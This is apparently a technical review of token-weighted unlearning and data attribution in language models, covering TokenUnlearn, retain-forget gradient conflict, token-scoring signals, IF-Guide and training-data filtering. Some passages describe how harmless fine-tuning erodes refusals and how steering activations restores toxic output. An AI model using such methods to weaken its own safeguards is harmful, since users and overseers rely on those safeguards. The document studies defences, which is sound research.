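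Every method had the same limit on side effects, so none could come out ahead just by taking the largest or smallest step. But the MMLU score left out all questions about biology and health, the subjects where forgetting hazardous biology is most likely to cause damage, as the loss of virology knowledge in the WMDP experiments showed.

Sondej and colleagues also tried to protect individual retained examples by adding up the absolute values of their gradients, so that benefits to one text could not cancel out harm to another. This did worse than the simple sign rule, perhaps because it also counts helpful changes as damage.

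### The curvature objection

Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* that fine-tuning that weakens refusals can start at right angles to all the directions the trainer wants to protect and still bend toward them later.

Suppose a new task depends on a parameter x, refusals depend on a parameter y, and the fine-tuning loss is −x(1 + y). Both parameters start at zero, where the gradient is (−1, 0), so the first step changes only x. After a short training time t, x has grown to about t, the gradient for y is about −t, and y has grown to about t²/2. If the harm to refusals is y², it is about t⁴/4, so doubling the training time multiplies the harm by about 16.

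In general, the parameters move by approximately

−t·g + ½t²·Hg

where g is the initial fine-tuning gradient and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the fine-tuning loss. Springer and colleagues prove that harm grows at least in proportion to t⁴ early in training under three conditions: the protected behavior depends mainly on a few directions in parameter space, g is almost perpendicular to those directions, and Hg is not.

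The argument is a direct problem for token weights that a trainer chooses once from the original model's gradients, because a token with no overlap at the start can acquire some as the model changes. Springer and colleagues extend the objection to projections that fix the protected directions in advance, but their proof is less conclusive there. It describes a run that starts perpendicular to those directions and then follows the ordinary gradient. In the example, removing the y component at every step would keep y at zero. A fixed projection fails mainly if the protected directions change during training, which the t⁴ law does not measure. Their objection exempts projections that the trainer keeps updating. PCGrad and MUDMAN both recompute the retain gradient during training, although each step still has a finite length and can do some harm through curvature.

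The experiments used two small chat models, fine-tuned on seven data sets either with LoRA or by training all the parameters. Another model rated their responses to 520 harmful requests on a scale from 1 (harmless) to 5 (most harmful).

| Training data | Qwen3-1.7B, LoRA | Qwen3-1.7B, all parameters | Llama-3.2-3B, LoRA | Llama-3.2-3B, all parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
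| Dialogue summaries | 2.07 | 2.15 | 1.10 | 1.77 |
| 100 mathematics problems | 3.63 | 3.42 | 1.10 | 1.38 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.92 | 3.86 | 2.46 | 3.65 |
| Openly harmful examples | 4.55 | 3.98 | 4.89 | 4.51 |

Training on harmless data made models much more harmful in some runs, but two of the Llama runs with LoRA ended no more harmful than the original model. So either the three conditions do not always hold or their effect can be negligible.

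Springer and colleagues also measured how far each model had moved along the directions that mattered most for safe responses. When all parameters were trained, this distance separated the dangerous data sets from the ordinary ones, with one exception. With LoRA, the distance had no clear relation to whether the data set was dangerous. They did not measure Hg because it required too much computation, so the experiments don't show whether curvature caused the movement.

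*When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) adds evidence that the protected directions change. During harmless fine-tuning, the parameters to which safe behavior was most sensitive became concentrated in the later layers. A projection computed from the original model would not account for that shift. The paper also finds that conflicting gradients are sufficient but not necessary to weaken refusals, so removing the conflicting examples from the training data does not guarantee that refusals will be preserved.

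## The signal-to-noise argument for training on selected tokens

A fixed token mask is still the simplest way to try to limit collateral damage. Wu and Zhou support it with a mathematical argument that tokens without targeted knowledge mostly add noise, so training only on the target tokens improves the signal-to-noise ratio. Their method, TokenUnlearn, did well on TOFU and WMDP, but the argument has gaps.

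### The theorem

Let K be the set of target tokens in a sequence of T tokens. Wu and Zhou assume that every useful change to the parameters lies in a small "unlearning subspace" U. The mean gradient of each target token lies inside U, and the mean gradient of every other token is perpendicular to U. As before, the signal is the squared length of the weighted gradient's component inside U, and the noise is the squared length of its component outside U.

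They also limit how strongly the outside parts of different tokens' gradients correlate. Writing hₜ for the part of gₜ outside U, they assume for any two tokens s and t that

|E[hₛ · hₜ]| ≤ ρ √(E|hₛ|² · E|hₜ|²)

where ρ = 0 means no correlation. The squared length of Σₜwₜhₜ consists of one squared term per token and a cross term for each pair of tokens. Using ρ to bound the cross terms gives

expected noise ≤ (1 + ρ(T − 1)) · Σₜ wₜ² E|hₜ|²

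The sum on the right has T terms with uniform weights and |K| terms with a mask that keeps exactly the target tokens. If all tokens are equally noisy and the mask leaves the signal unchanged, the signal-to-noise ratio improves by a factor of about T/|K|.

### The 100-token example with a mask

In the earlier example, 5 target tokens each contribute a mean of 1 along the wanted direction u, and 95 off-target tokens each contribute m = 0.1 along the unwanted direction v. Every token adds noise with variance 1 in each direction. With 5 of the 100 tokens selected, T/|K| is 20.

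| Training step | Signal along u | Noise variance in each direction | Off-target pull along v |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tokens, one sequence | 5 | 100 | 9.5 |
| All tokens, average of 20 sequences | 5 | 5 | 9.5 |
| Only the 5 target tokens, one sequence | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 20 tokens including the 5 targets, one sequence | 5 | 20 | 1.5 |

The mask cuts the noise variance from 100 to 5. A batch 20 times larger gives the same reduction but takes 20 times the computation. The mask also removes the 95m term from the gradient, which a larger batch does not.

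Wu and Zhou count random error along u as signal, so their ratio can fall when a larger batch makes the gradient estimate more accurate. With all tokens, the ratio is 125/190.25, or 0.66, for one sequence and 30/95.25, or 0.31, for an average of 20 sequences. With the mask and one sequence, it is 30/5, or 6.

If sampling noise caused most collateral damage, larger batches should reduce that damage. Some evidence from image models suggests they do so only up to a point. *How Hard Can It Be?* (2026) tried batches of 128 to 2,048 and found that only the smallest ones noticeably hurt performance on retained data. In *LoReUn* (2025), larger batches improved forgetting and left performance on other data largely unchanged, but batch size also affected how well the method could weight its examples. Neither experiment provides much evidence about tokens in a language model.

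### Whether the gain is T/|K|

The proof of the T/|K| improvement divides one upper bound by another, which does not establish a minimum gain because the true noise can be far below either bound. In the example with m = 0.1, ρ is about 0.01, and the bounds are about 200 for all tokens and 10 for the mask. The actual values are 190 and 5, so the mask reduces noise by a factor of 38, while the ratio of the bounds is only about 20. The ratio can also overstate the benefit if the off-target gradients point in opposing directions, because they then partly cancel when all the tokens train together, and masking them gains little.

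The bounds are exact when ρ = 0. In the example, this requires m = 0, which leaves only sampling noise, and a larger batch removes that as effectively as masking does. The theorem is therefore most reliable where masking has the least benefit beyond saving computation.

The factor T/|K| also holds only if the mask selects all the target tokens and no others. In general, sampling noise falls by a factor of T divided by the number of tokens selected. TokenUnlearn keeps the top-scoring 20% of tokens, and for that case Wu and Zhou derive only an 80% reduction in the noise bound, a factor of 5. In the last row of the table, such a mask lowers the noise variance by a factor of 5 and the pull from 9.5 to 1.5. If it also missed one of the five target tokens, the signal would fall from 5 to 4.

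### Whether target gradients agree

Wu and Zhou also state a lower bound on the signal-to-noise ratio. Its numerator is c²σ², where c is the total weight on the target tokens and σ² is the smallest expected squared length, inside U, of any target token's gradient. This numerator cannot be right in general, because two target tokens with gradients of 1 and −1 along u give c = 2 and σ² = 1, and so a numerator of 4, even though the gradients sum to zero.

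The bound can fail even when the target gradients agree on average. In the 100-token example, c = 5, and σ² = 2 because the expected squared length includes the noise variance. The numerator is therefore 50. If m = 0, the bound implies a ratio of at least 50/5 = 10 under the mask, but the actual ratio is 30/5 = 6. The bound would hold if σ² were instead a lower limit on the inner product of any two target tokens' mean gradients.

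The comparison between masked and unmasked training doesn't depend on this bound, because both sums include the same target gradients. But if those gradients nearly cancel, neither kind of training removes much knowledge.

*UIPE* (2025) reports that related facts in a language model often have gradients that point in similar directions (high cosine similarity). This supports the idea that target gradients agree. It also suggests a risk, because facts the trainer wants to keep can be closely related to the ones to be forgotten, and their gradients may be similar too.

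Mircea, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws*, found much less agreement in pretraining. They trained language models with 14 million to 472 million parameters and measured how much the changes in loss on individual tokens cancelled out:

1 − |Σᵢ Δℓᵢ| / Σᵢ |Δℓᵢ|

The measure of how much loss changes cancel across tokens is 0 if the loss changes in the same direction on every token and 1 if gains and losses balance exactly. It rose from about 0.5 to 0.95 as progress slowed early in training, enough to reduce the overall improvement tenfold. The typical change on a single token shrank by a factor of only 1.5 over the same period. The tokens' gradients also cancelled strongly. Mircea and colleagues attribute this to systematic opposition between tokens, although many independent gradients scattered around zero would also give a value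 near 1. A forget set about 20 authors is much narrower than pretraining text, so its target gradients may point in more similar directions.

### Whether the subspaces separate

The assumption that target gradients lie in their own subspace is the hardest to justify, because the same parameters produce the predictions in every context. Several studies have compared gradients on forget and retain data. When both gradients come from losses to be minimized, a negative cosine between them means that forgetting and retaining conflict.

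*Modeling LLM Unlearning as an Asymmetric Two-Task Learning Problem* (2026) found a negative average cosine for every unlearning method it tested. *AIM* (2026) measured an average of about −0.12 across layers at the first unlearning step in the vision-language model LLaVA-1.5-7B, with stronger conflict in later encoder layers. The average cosine is small, but its effect can add up over many steps, and averaging the retain gradient can obscure larger conflicts with individual facts.

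Separation can also depend on how the network was trained. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) studied grokking, in which a network suddenly begins to do well on new data long after fitting its training data. The study compared ordinary loss gradients, so here a high positive cosine makes it hard to raise one loss without raising the other. The cosine between forget and retain gradients was 0.999 before grokking, and they were nearly perpendicular afterwards.

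None of these measurements isolates target tokens, so in language models much of the conflict could come from the off-target tokens that a mask would remove. Yüce and colleagues ran a more direct test. They trained Llama-3.2-1B to forget 20 TOFU authors, using either all the answer tokens or only those that existing labels marked as specific to the facts being forgotten. The table shows the percentage drop in answer quality, as rated by another language model, on the forget set (forgetting) and the retain set (damage).

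| Forget loss | Tokens | Forgetting | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | All | 37.8 | 13.0 |
| Gradient ascent | Labelled targets | 47.4 | 7.9 |
| Gradient ascent with a saturation weight | All | 50.0 | 8.5 |
| Gradient ascent with a saturation weight | Labelled targets | 90.2 | 3.9 |

Under plain gradient ascent, using correct labels reduced the damage by about 40%. A saturation weight did slightly better without any labels, and combining the two did best by far. These are single runs, but they suggest that the target tokens' own gradients cause considerable damage when nothing limits them.

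Token weights can also be derived without assuming separate subspaces. *TIP* (2026), a study of training one model to imitate another, looks for the weights that lower the loss most in a single step. The best weight for a token is proportional to

(G · E[gₜ]) / E|gₜ|²

where G is the gradient of the loss the trainer wants to lower. A token whose mean gradient is perpendicular to G gets a weight of zero, and one that overlaps slightly with G gets a small weight. A strict mask would discard that token's contribution. However, the derivation ignores correlations between tokens, so it cannot account for a pull that many tokens share.

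### TokenUnlearn in practice

TokenUnlearn chooses which answer tokens to train on by hiding all the nouns in the question and measuring how much the log probability of each answer token changes. It combines this score with a smaller term for the model's uncertainty and keeps the top 20% of tokens in each answer. For WMDP, it hides noun phrases in the training passages instead. Training also includes a KL penalty on retain text.

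Wu and Zhou added this mask to gradient ascent and three other methods. WGA is gradient ascent with a saturation weight, NPO treats the forget text as rejected responses, and RMU disturbs the network's activations. The table shows the results for Qwen-3-8B. The retain and unlearn scores come from TOFU and measure extraction strength, the share of an answer that the model can complete word for word when given the rest. MMLU accuracy, in percent, comes from the WMDP runs. Each cell gives the result without the mask, then with it.

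| Method | Retain score (higher is better) | Unlearn score (lower is better) | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.454 → 0.662 | 0.174 → 0.121 | 56.2 → 58.6 |
| WGA | 0.576 → 0.686 | 0.107 → 0.072 | 58.2 → 60.4 |
| NPO | 0.493 → 0.639 | 0.168 → 0.114 | 57.1 → 61.6 |
| RMU | 0.404 → 0.584 | 0.137 → 0.081 | 57.5 → 62.3 |

Before unlearning, the model scored 0.885, 0.903 and 66.3. The mask improved both TOFU scores in all 12 combinations of model and method. On WMDP, it lowered accuracy on hazardous biology and cybersecurity questions and raised MMLU scores in all eight combinations. With NPO on Qwen-3-8B, for example, biology accuracy fell from 42.6% to 40.8%.

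Much of the damage remained. The mask recovered about a third of the retain score that Qwen-3-8B had lost with WGA, and about half of the MMLU accuracy lost with NPO. On TOFU's broader measure of utility, which also covers real authors and general facts, WGA had lowered the score from 0.760 to 0.582, and the mask raised it only to 0.605. If the subspaces separated cleanly and the mask selected the right tokens, the recovery should have been nearly complete.

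Selecting 20% of the tokens worked best in a test with WGA on TOFU. With 10%, the model kept too much of the knowledge it was meant to unlearn. With 60%, the retain score was about 0.63 and the unlearn score about 0.13. Wu and Zhou write that this test used Llama-2-7B, but the caption of their plot names Qwen-3-8B. The scores at 60% are close to those of Llama-2-7B without any mask (0.642 and 0.126). If the test used Llama-2-7B, masking 40% of the tokens brought no benefit, although the noise bound would have fallen by 40%.

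### Step size and the balance with the KL penalty

The mask also changes the size of the forget loss. Wu and Zhou sum the token losses without dividing by the number of tokens kept, so masking 80% of the tokens usually shrinks the forget gradient while the KL penalty stays the same. They acknowledge the change in gradient size and call it intentional, because it concentrates the update on important tokens. Adam would restore much of the update's length, but not the original balance between the forget loss and the KL penalty.

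The soft version of TokenUnlearn, which gives every token a positive weight, changes this balance even more. As defined, its weights sum to 1 over an answer, so the average weight in a 100-token answer is 0.01, compared with 1 under uniform weighting. The weights are also fairly even, since no token can get more than 7.4 times the weight of another. Yet on Qwen-3-8B the soft version achieved between 74% and 94% of the mask's gain in retain score, depending on the method. Some of that gain may come from a relatively stronger KL penalty.

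A weaker forget loss is unlikely to explain everything, because it should also reduce forgetting, but the mask increased forgetting. In *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025), raising the learning rate or the weight on the forget loss improved forgetting but often broke the model. A run with a weight of 0.2 on every token would help separate the two explanations, as would a mask that keeps a random 20% of tokens. Random masks provided most of the benefit in the earlier experiments on low-perplexity tokens, but Wu and Zhou report no such comparison.

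Koh, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest*, kept the average weight at 1 but gave more weight to tokens where the model was uncertain. When they trained Llama-3.2-3B to forget 20 TOFU authors, utility fell by 3.7%, compared with 4.4% for uniform gradient ascent. In a statistical test, the weighted model's outputs were indistinguishable from those of a model never trained on those authors, while the uniformly trained model's outputs could still be told apart. Choosing tokens can therefore help without a change in total weight, although the length of the gradient may still change. The benefit depends on which tokens are chosen, since in the same setting, masks that kept only nouns or only named entities were worse than uniform gradient ascent at both forgetting and preserving utility.

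The unmasked methods might also have done better with more tuning. Yüce and colleagues used an automated search to tune every method they compared. Their unmasked WGA run on Llama-3.1-8B lowered extraction strength from 0.979 to 0.046 on the forget set, and only from 0.992 to 0.970 on the retain set. Wu and Zhou's masked WGA run on Qwen-3-8B lowered it from 0.885 to 0.686 on the retain set. The comparison is loose because the models and retain losses differ, but an unmasked method clearly doesn't have to forget many of the retained answers.

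### Testing whether the knowledge is gone

A method can score well on extraction strength by suppressing the exact wording of an answer. In Yüce and colleagues' tests, a method that masks everything except nouns had nearly the same gap between retain and forget extraction strength as their own method (0.712 against 0.717). They then rephrased the questions, tried to prompt the model into recalling the facts, and had another model judge the answers. By this measure, forgetting minus damage was 35.4 points for the noun-only method and 78.1 for theirs. Wu and Zhou's retain and unlearn scores may therefore overstate how much knowledge a mask removes.

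Wu and Zhou also did no relearning tests, which check how much of the knowledge returns after brief retraining. They warn that traces of the knowledge may survive because their method trains on so few tokens. A masked run can lower the probability of "Historical Fiction" at the end of one sentence but leave the model able to recall the genre in another.

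## Ways of finding the tokens that carry a behavior

A person reading "Carmen Montenegro predominantly writes in the genre of Historical Fiction" can mark the last two words as the fact to be forgotten. Marking a billion tokens of web text by hand is impractical, so a program has to score the tokens and select those with the highest scores. Most scores need only the probabilities from one or two models, but each measures something slightly different from what the trainer wants to measure.

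### Comparing two models

Lin, Gou and colleagues (2024), in *RHO-1*, looked for tokens worth learning. They compared the model in training with a reference model trained on a small, carefully chosen data set. The excess loss of token t is

eₜ = ℓₜ(current) − ℓₜ(reference) = log(p_ref / p_cur)

where p_ref and p_cur are the probabilities the two models give the observed token. If the current model gives it 0.05 and the reference 0.60, the excess loss is log 12, or about 2.5. A digit in a random serial number has a high loss under both models, so its excess loss is near zero. A word such as "the", which both models predict well, also scores near zero. A high score therefore marks a token that the model has not learned yet but could.

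Lin and colleagues continued pretraining TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, on 15 billion tokens from mathematical web pages. They computed the loss only on the 60% of tokens with the highest excess loss. The model averaged 38.1% on nine mathematics tests, compared with 21.6% when trained on every token. However, excess loss depends entirely on the reference data and cannot be used to find an error that the reference model has also learned.

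For unlearning, the comparison has to run the other way, because the model already predicts the forget set better than a reference model would. Wan, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2025), in *Not Every Token Needs Forgetting*, train one assistant model on all the data and another on the retain set alone. They select a token if

|p_full − p_retain| > γ

where γ is a threshold, and they also aim to include the two tokens on either side, to catch the whole phrase.

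Suppose the full model gives every word in the Montenegro sentence a probability of 0.99. If the retain model gives "Historical" 0.05 and "genre" 0.98, the fact scores 0.94 and the ordinary word scores 0.01. But if the retain model gives more probability to "mostly" or "primarily" and only 0.10 to "predominantly", that word scores 0.89, almost as much as "Historical". The score is high for whatever the full model learned from the forget set, including its exact wording. Adding neighbors then brings in more ordinary words.

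The assistants can be very simple. On TOFU and a set of BBC news articles, Wan and colleagues found that n-gram models, which only count short word sequences, worked about as well as fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter models. The benefit on the news articles was small: gradient ascent combined with ordinary training on the retain set lowered the score for retained knowledge from 0.55 to 0.17, and selecting tokens with n-grams raised it only to 0.20. For knowledge from pretraining, there is also usually no model trained on everything except the target.

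### Hiding part of the text

TokenUnlearn needs only one model, because Wu and Zhou score each answer token mainly by how much its log probability changes when they hide the question's nouns. This score could easily miss a fact if the answer repeats a name from the question. If "Carmen Montenegro" appears in the answer before "Historical", hiding her name in the question may barely change the log probability of "Historical". The first mention of her name in the answer would score highly even though it reveals nothing, because the model copies it from the question.

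In *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten*, Zhou, Zytko and colleagues (2025) hide one answer word at a time and have DistilBERT, a small model that fills gaps using the words on both sides, guess it. They label the word general if the guess is correct and unwanted if it is wrong. This rule would label an unusual adverb as unwanted and an easily guessed fact as general. Alternatively, they ask ChatGPT-4 to sort the words.

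### Confidence and entropy

The signals that take the least compute use only p, the model's probability for the observed token. A saturation weight, pᵝ with β > 0, is largest where the model is confident in that token. The opposite signal, 1 − p, is called "importance" in this literature and is largest where the model is unsure. The rationale is that grammar makes function words predictable, whereas other names or dates could have appeared in the same place.

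However, a model also predicts memorized names confidently, so confidence separates facts from grammar poorly in the model that needs unlearning. Koh and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-1B on TOFU and found that it gave the informative words in the forget set an average probability of 0.957, compared with 0.415 for a model trained without the forget set.

Entropy uses the whole predicted distribution:

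Hₜ = −Σₖ pₜ(k) log pₜ(k)

Koh and colleagues' method weights each token by its entropy divided by the average entropy in the answer, on the theory that a name has many plausible alternatives and "the" has few. For example, when the observed token has probability 0.5, the entropy is 0.69 if a single alternative has the other half and 4.15 if 1,000 alternatives share it equally.

Entropy is also high wherever a writer could have phrased something differently. One TOFU answer contains the phrase "both had respectable professions" about an author's parents, and then names them. Yüce and colleagues found that entropy gave considerable weight to "both", "had" and "respectable". A noun mask, which uses a grammar parser to select nouns, excludes those three words but includes "professions" and any name repeated from the question.

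### Conflict with the retain set

Yüce and colleagues start from the damage that suppressing a token would do. Let R(θ) be the retain loss, R* its lowest possible value, fᵢ(θ) the forget loss on token i, and f_min the lowest value that the forget loss can take. The retain conflict of a set A of forget tokens is

κ(A) = min over θ of [R(θ) − R* + Σ_{i∈A} (fᵢ(θ) − f_min)]

The difference R(θ) − R* is the harm to the retain set, and the sum measures how far the tokens in A are from full suppression. If κ(A) is zero, some parameter setting fully suppresses every token in A without harming the retain set. The definition needs a forget loss with a minimum, which plain gradient ascent lacks because log p has no lower bound. Yüce and colleagues use pᵝ log p, whose minimum is −1/(eβ).

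Their separation assumption says that the forget tokens divide into a forget-specific set F and a structural set S such that

κ(F) ≤ ε, and κ({i}) ≥ ε + δ for every token i in S

with ε at least zero and δ above zero. All the forget-specific tokens can then be suppressed together at almost no cost, while suppressing even one structural token costs noticeably more.

The recovery theorem assumes a trainer who jointly chooses the parameters and a mask of exactly k tokens to minimize the retain loss plus the masked forget loss. If k is at most the size of F, every optimal mask lies inside F, so if k equals the size of F, the optimal mask is F itself. The proof relies on conflict never falling as tokens are added to a set. Any k tokens from F therefore have a conflict of at most ε, while a mask with even one structural token has a conflict of at least ε + δ, so it cannot be optimal.

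The assumption can fail for a word like "Fiction", which completes the fact about Montenegro but also occurs in ordinary text. With β = 1, the forget loss is p log p, which has a minimum of −0.37 at p = 0.37. Suppose first that the model cannot tell contexts apart and has a single probability p for "Fiction" after "Historical". The phrase occurs once in the retain set, and the retain loss is lowest at p = 1. Lowering p from 1 to 0.37 would improve the forget loss by 0.37 but raise the retain loss by 1, so the best choice is p = 1, with a conflict of 0.37. The same calculation for "writes" after "predominantly" also gives 0.37, so there is no gap in conflict between the fact and the grammar.

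Now suppose the model can tell every context apart. Because Montenegro's name never occurs in the retain set, the model can suppress both "Fiction" and "writes" after her name and keep them everywhere else. The conflict is then zero for both words, so both count as forget-specific. The assumption can hold only between these extremes, when the model can isolate the fact but not the grammar around it. Yüce and colleagues acknowledge that the separation may be only approximate in natural language.

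In practice, training takes a limited number of steps from the original model rather than searching all possible parameters. During those steps, suppressing "writes" in one sentence may well affect other sentences, even if some distant parameter setting would avoid this. The useful signal is therefore probably interference during training, which the theorem does not measure.

Computing κ for each token would take a separate optimization, so Yüce and colleagues' method, Alternating Token-Weighted Unlearning (ATWU), learns the scores during unlearning. A token's score is σ(v·hₜ), where hₜ holds the model's internal features at that position, v is a learned vector, and σ maps the result to between 0 and 1. Every token starts at 0.5. Training alternates between updating v and updating the model. One penalty pushes scores toward 0 or 1, and another keeps their average near a fraction the trainer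 has to guess.

The scores depend on the model changing while the scores are being learned. When Yüce and colleagues trained v on a fixed model that had memorized the forget set, v did not find the answer words, though it did when trained on a model that had never seen the forget set. Small forget sets also give the scorer little to learn from, and ATWU gained less when there were only two authors to forget.

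### Accuracy on TOFU

Yüce and colleagues compared eight signals by how well they rank the tokens within each TOFU answer. They used AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen target token scores higher than a randomly chosen off-target token, with ties counting half. A perfect ranking gives 100% and guessing gives 50%.

| Signal | Tokens with high scores | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Saturation | Those the model predicts confidently | 33 |
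| Log-probability threshold | Those below a set log probability | 54–63 |
| Difference between two language models | Those that only the full model predicts well | 54–63 |
| Difference between two n-gram models | The same, with word counts | 54–63 |
| Importance | Those the model predicts with little confidence | 67–68 |
| Entropy | Those with many plausible alternatives | 67–68 |
| Noun mask | Nouns | 67–68 |
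| ATWU | Those with high learned scores | 75 |

Saturation and importance rank the tokens by the same number in opposite orders, so their scores must add up to about 100. Saturation scores only 33 because high-confidence tokens usually serve a grammatical function, so confidence is still informative. Saturation weights are still useful in unlearning because they slow suppression, as the earlier comparison with labelled targets suggested.

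The labels behind these figures come from Zhou and colleagues, whose ChatGPT-4 and DistilBERT methods for sorting words are described above. Yüce and colleagues describe the labels as generated by a language model, so they are not a human standard. The choice of labels seems to matter. With a different set that marks only the core of each answer, Koh and colleagues got 66 for importance and at least 72 for entropy. Yüce and colleagues' results do not show this entropy lead of six points or more, which is nearly as large as ATWU's lead over entropy in those results. The comparison also did not test hiding the question's nouns.

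Better scores are possible. Yüce and colleagues trained a linear scorer on the labels, using the internal features of Llama-3.1-8B, and it separated the two kinds of token well after about a fifth of one pass through the forget set. So the model's features contain the distinction, but it is hard to find without labels.

### Influence functions and IF-Guide

None of these signals directly estimates what training on a token does to a behavior. Influence functions do. Suppose a trained model is at a minimum of its loss, and the trainer adds a little extra weight α to the loss on one example. The minimum then moves by about −αH⁻¹g, where g is the gradient of that example's loss and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. If q is the gradient of the log probability of some output, the influence of the example on that output is

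−qᵀH⁻¹g

A positive value means more training on the example would make the output more likely. A language model's H is far too large to invert, so practitioners use an approximation called EK-FAC, which treats the layers as independent.

In *IF-GUIDE* (2025), Coalson, Bae and colleagues first tried removing whole training examples. They trained Pythia-160M, a small language model, on a billion tokens of web text, scored each example by its average influence on toxic completions, removed the highest-scoring ones and retrained from scratch. Removing up to 10% of the data lowered toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half the data lowered it by 33% but raised perplexity by 21%.

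The trouble is that toxic sentences are also English sentences. Text that teaches punctuation or the use of "the" makes them likelier, along with everything else. Coalson and colleagues therefore subtract the influence on harmless completions and score each token separately:

Sₜ = −(q_toxic − q_safe)ᵀ H⁻¹ gₜ

Here q_toxic and q_safe are the average gradients over toxic and harmless completions. A comma with an influence of 5 on both kinds of completion scores zero, while an insult with an influence of 3 on toxic completions and 0.5 on harmless ones scores 2.5.

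Selecting the highest scores was still ineffective, because many were isolated tokens in irrelevant documents. IF-Guide keeps tokens above the 99th percentile and ranks documents by both the number of such tokens and the sum of their scores. It then works down the ranking, taking each high-scoring token and its immediate neighbors, until it has selected 2% of all tokens. With T for the selected set, the training objective is

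L = Σ_{t∉T} ℓₜ − λ Σ_{t∈T} ℓₜ

With the default λ = 1, selected tokens have a weight of −1 and all others have a weight of 1.

Coalson and colleagues measured toxicity by generating 25 short completions for each of up to 10,000 prompts and scoring each completion from 0 to 1 with a classifier. The table shows results for Pythia-1B. The researchers measured perplexity and the accuracy of predicting a passage's last word on text they had screened for toxicity, so these two metrics measure collateral damage.

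| Method | Average highest toxicity | Prompts with a toxic completion | Perplexity | Last-word accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.585 | 59.1% | 18.7 | 50.9% |
| Removing toxic examples | 0.375 | 35.7% | 18.6 | 49.1% |
| DPO | 0.437 | 43.3% | 19.1 | 54.4% |
| Steering outputs with a reward model | 0.162 | 13.8% | not reported | 52.2% |
| IF-Guide | 0.118 | 6.5% | 22.2 | 46.4% |

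IF-Guide reduced toxicity most, but it raised perplexity by 19%. Perplexity rose by 4% for Pythia-160M and by 29% for Llama-3.2-1B, and Coalson and colleagues attribute the larger increases to too little training data for the larger models. The classifier that measured toxicity also chose the toxic examples that define the score, so the results may overstate the method's benefit. When measured with a second classifier, built to detect subtler toxicity such as stereotyping, the average highest toxicity of Pythia-1B fell by 55%, compared with 80% in the table.

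Fine-tuning existing models with IF-Guide did less damage, raising perplexity by at most 6.5% while cutting the highest toxicity by a factor of 3.0 to 5.7. Scoring a billion tokens with Llama-3.2-1B took 145 hours on one H100 processor. Using Pythia-160M and further shortcuts reduced this to 7.5 hours, and the resulting scores worked nearly as well for training the larger models.

The trained models could still produce toxic text. Coalson and colleagues computed a direction for toxicity in the last layer of the IF-Guide model. When they shifted the activations the opposite way, almost every completion set became toxic. They take this as evidence that the model suppresses toxicity at least partly through a learned direction.

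### Whether broad behaviors sit in particular data

An insult is visible in the text, but a general habit, such as presenting both sides of a question, may not come from any particular tokens or even documents. Rosser and Lee tested this with OLMo 3 7B in a 2026 post on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research. They took a checkpoint from before the model's final training as an assistant and fine-tuned it with LoRA on about 25,000 example assistant responses.

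They studied seven behaviors, including bold formatting, politically liberal answers, telling users their feelings are valid, and refusing harmful requests. For each behavior, they scored every example with several methods, removed the highest-scoring 10% or 25%, and retrained. For most behaviors, this worked no better than removing the same number of examples at random. Only about 0.2% of the documents combined "valid" with a word such as "feeling" or "concern", yet removing the highest-scoring 10% did not make the model tell users their feelings were valid any less often. Deleting every bold marker from the training data also did not reduce the share of answers with bold text.

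Refusal was the exception. Filtering reduced it, and training on programming problems alone did not produce it, although that training produced all the other behaviors to some extent. Adding the highest-scoring examples to the programming problems brought refusal back.

The scoring methods did work when Rosser and Lee knew which examples caused the behavior. Training a model on risky financial advice makes it give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. They mixed 6,000 examples of such advice with 6,000 harmless conversations, then removed the 6,000 highest-scoring examples.

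| Method of choosing examples | Financial examples removed | Harmful answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | 0 | 18.7% |
| Random | 3,019 | 13.9% |
| Influence functions (EK-FAC) | 4,249 | 12.2% |
| Change in activations during fine-tuning | 4,058 | 6.1% |
| Probe (linear classifier on activations) | 4,583 | 2.7% |
| Language model as judge | 5,837 | 0% |

Influence functions found more of the financial examples than the activation method did, but removing the examples they found helped much less. The activation method was evidently better at finding the examples that mattered most.

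Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) reports a success on real training data. The behavior arose in OLMo 2 7B during DPO. Before that stage, the model refused certain harmful requests even when they came with a formatting instruction, such as a limit of 50 words. Afterwards it often complied. Goodfire, an AI interpretability company, represented the change by the vector

b = average of [h(response after DPO) − h(response before DPO)]

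where h is the average of the earlier model's activations over a response. Each training pair has a similar vector, h(preferred response) − h(rejected response), and its score is the cosine between that vector and b.

Removing the 30,000 highest-scoring of the 378,000 pairs and repeating DPO cut the harmful behavior by 63%, without lowering scores on mathematics, instruction following or a test for excessive refusal. Swapping the preferred and rejected responses in those pairs cut it by 78% but slightly lowered mathematics scores. Twenty language models had written the responses, and leaving out the data from the four worst cut the behavior by 84%.

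The two studies conflict less than they seem to. The behavior Goodfire studied was a failure to refuse, and refusal was also the one behavior that Rosser and Lee could filter. The scoring method is unlikely to explain the difference in results, since Rosser and Lee tried variants of Goodfire's approach, but the data differed more. In Goodfire's highest-scoring pairs, the preferred response complied with a harmful request and the rejected one refused, so training on these pairs directly reinforced the behavior. Comparing the two responses also largely cancels the style they share, whereas in ordinary fine-tuning every response also trains the model to act as an assistant.

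The starting models also differed. OLMo 2 mostly refused these requests before DPO, so it had to learn to comply from the later data. Rosser and Lee suspect that most of their behaviors already existed in OLMo 3 and that any assistant training brought them out. In support of this, starting the model's reasoning with "Okay," moved the original checkpoint toward the fine-tuned one on every behavior except refusal. Filtering worked somewhat better when they started from an earlier checkpoint that had been trained on less assistant-like text. They did not establish the cause. Their fine-tuned model also gave usable assistant answers only 49% of the time, compared with 98% for the published version.

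Masking a few tokens of an example is unlikely to work if removing the whole example does not. Negative weights can do more, because using them doesn't require finding the text that originally taught the behavior. Coalson and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia models with 2.8 and 12 billion parameters that had been trained on a different body of text. Giving toxic tokens in the new data negative weights reduced toxicity even more than it did in the smaller models.

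## Token weights and loss functions for suppressing learned content

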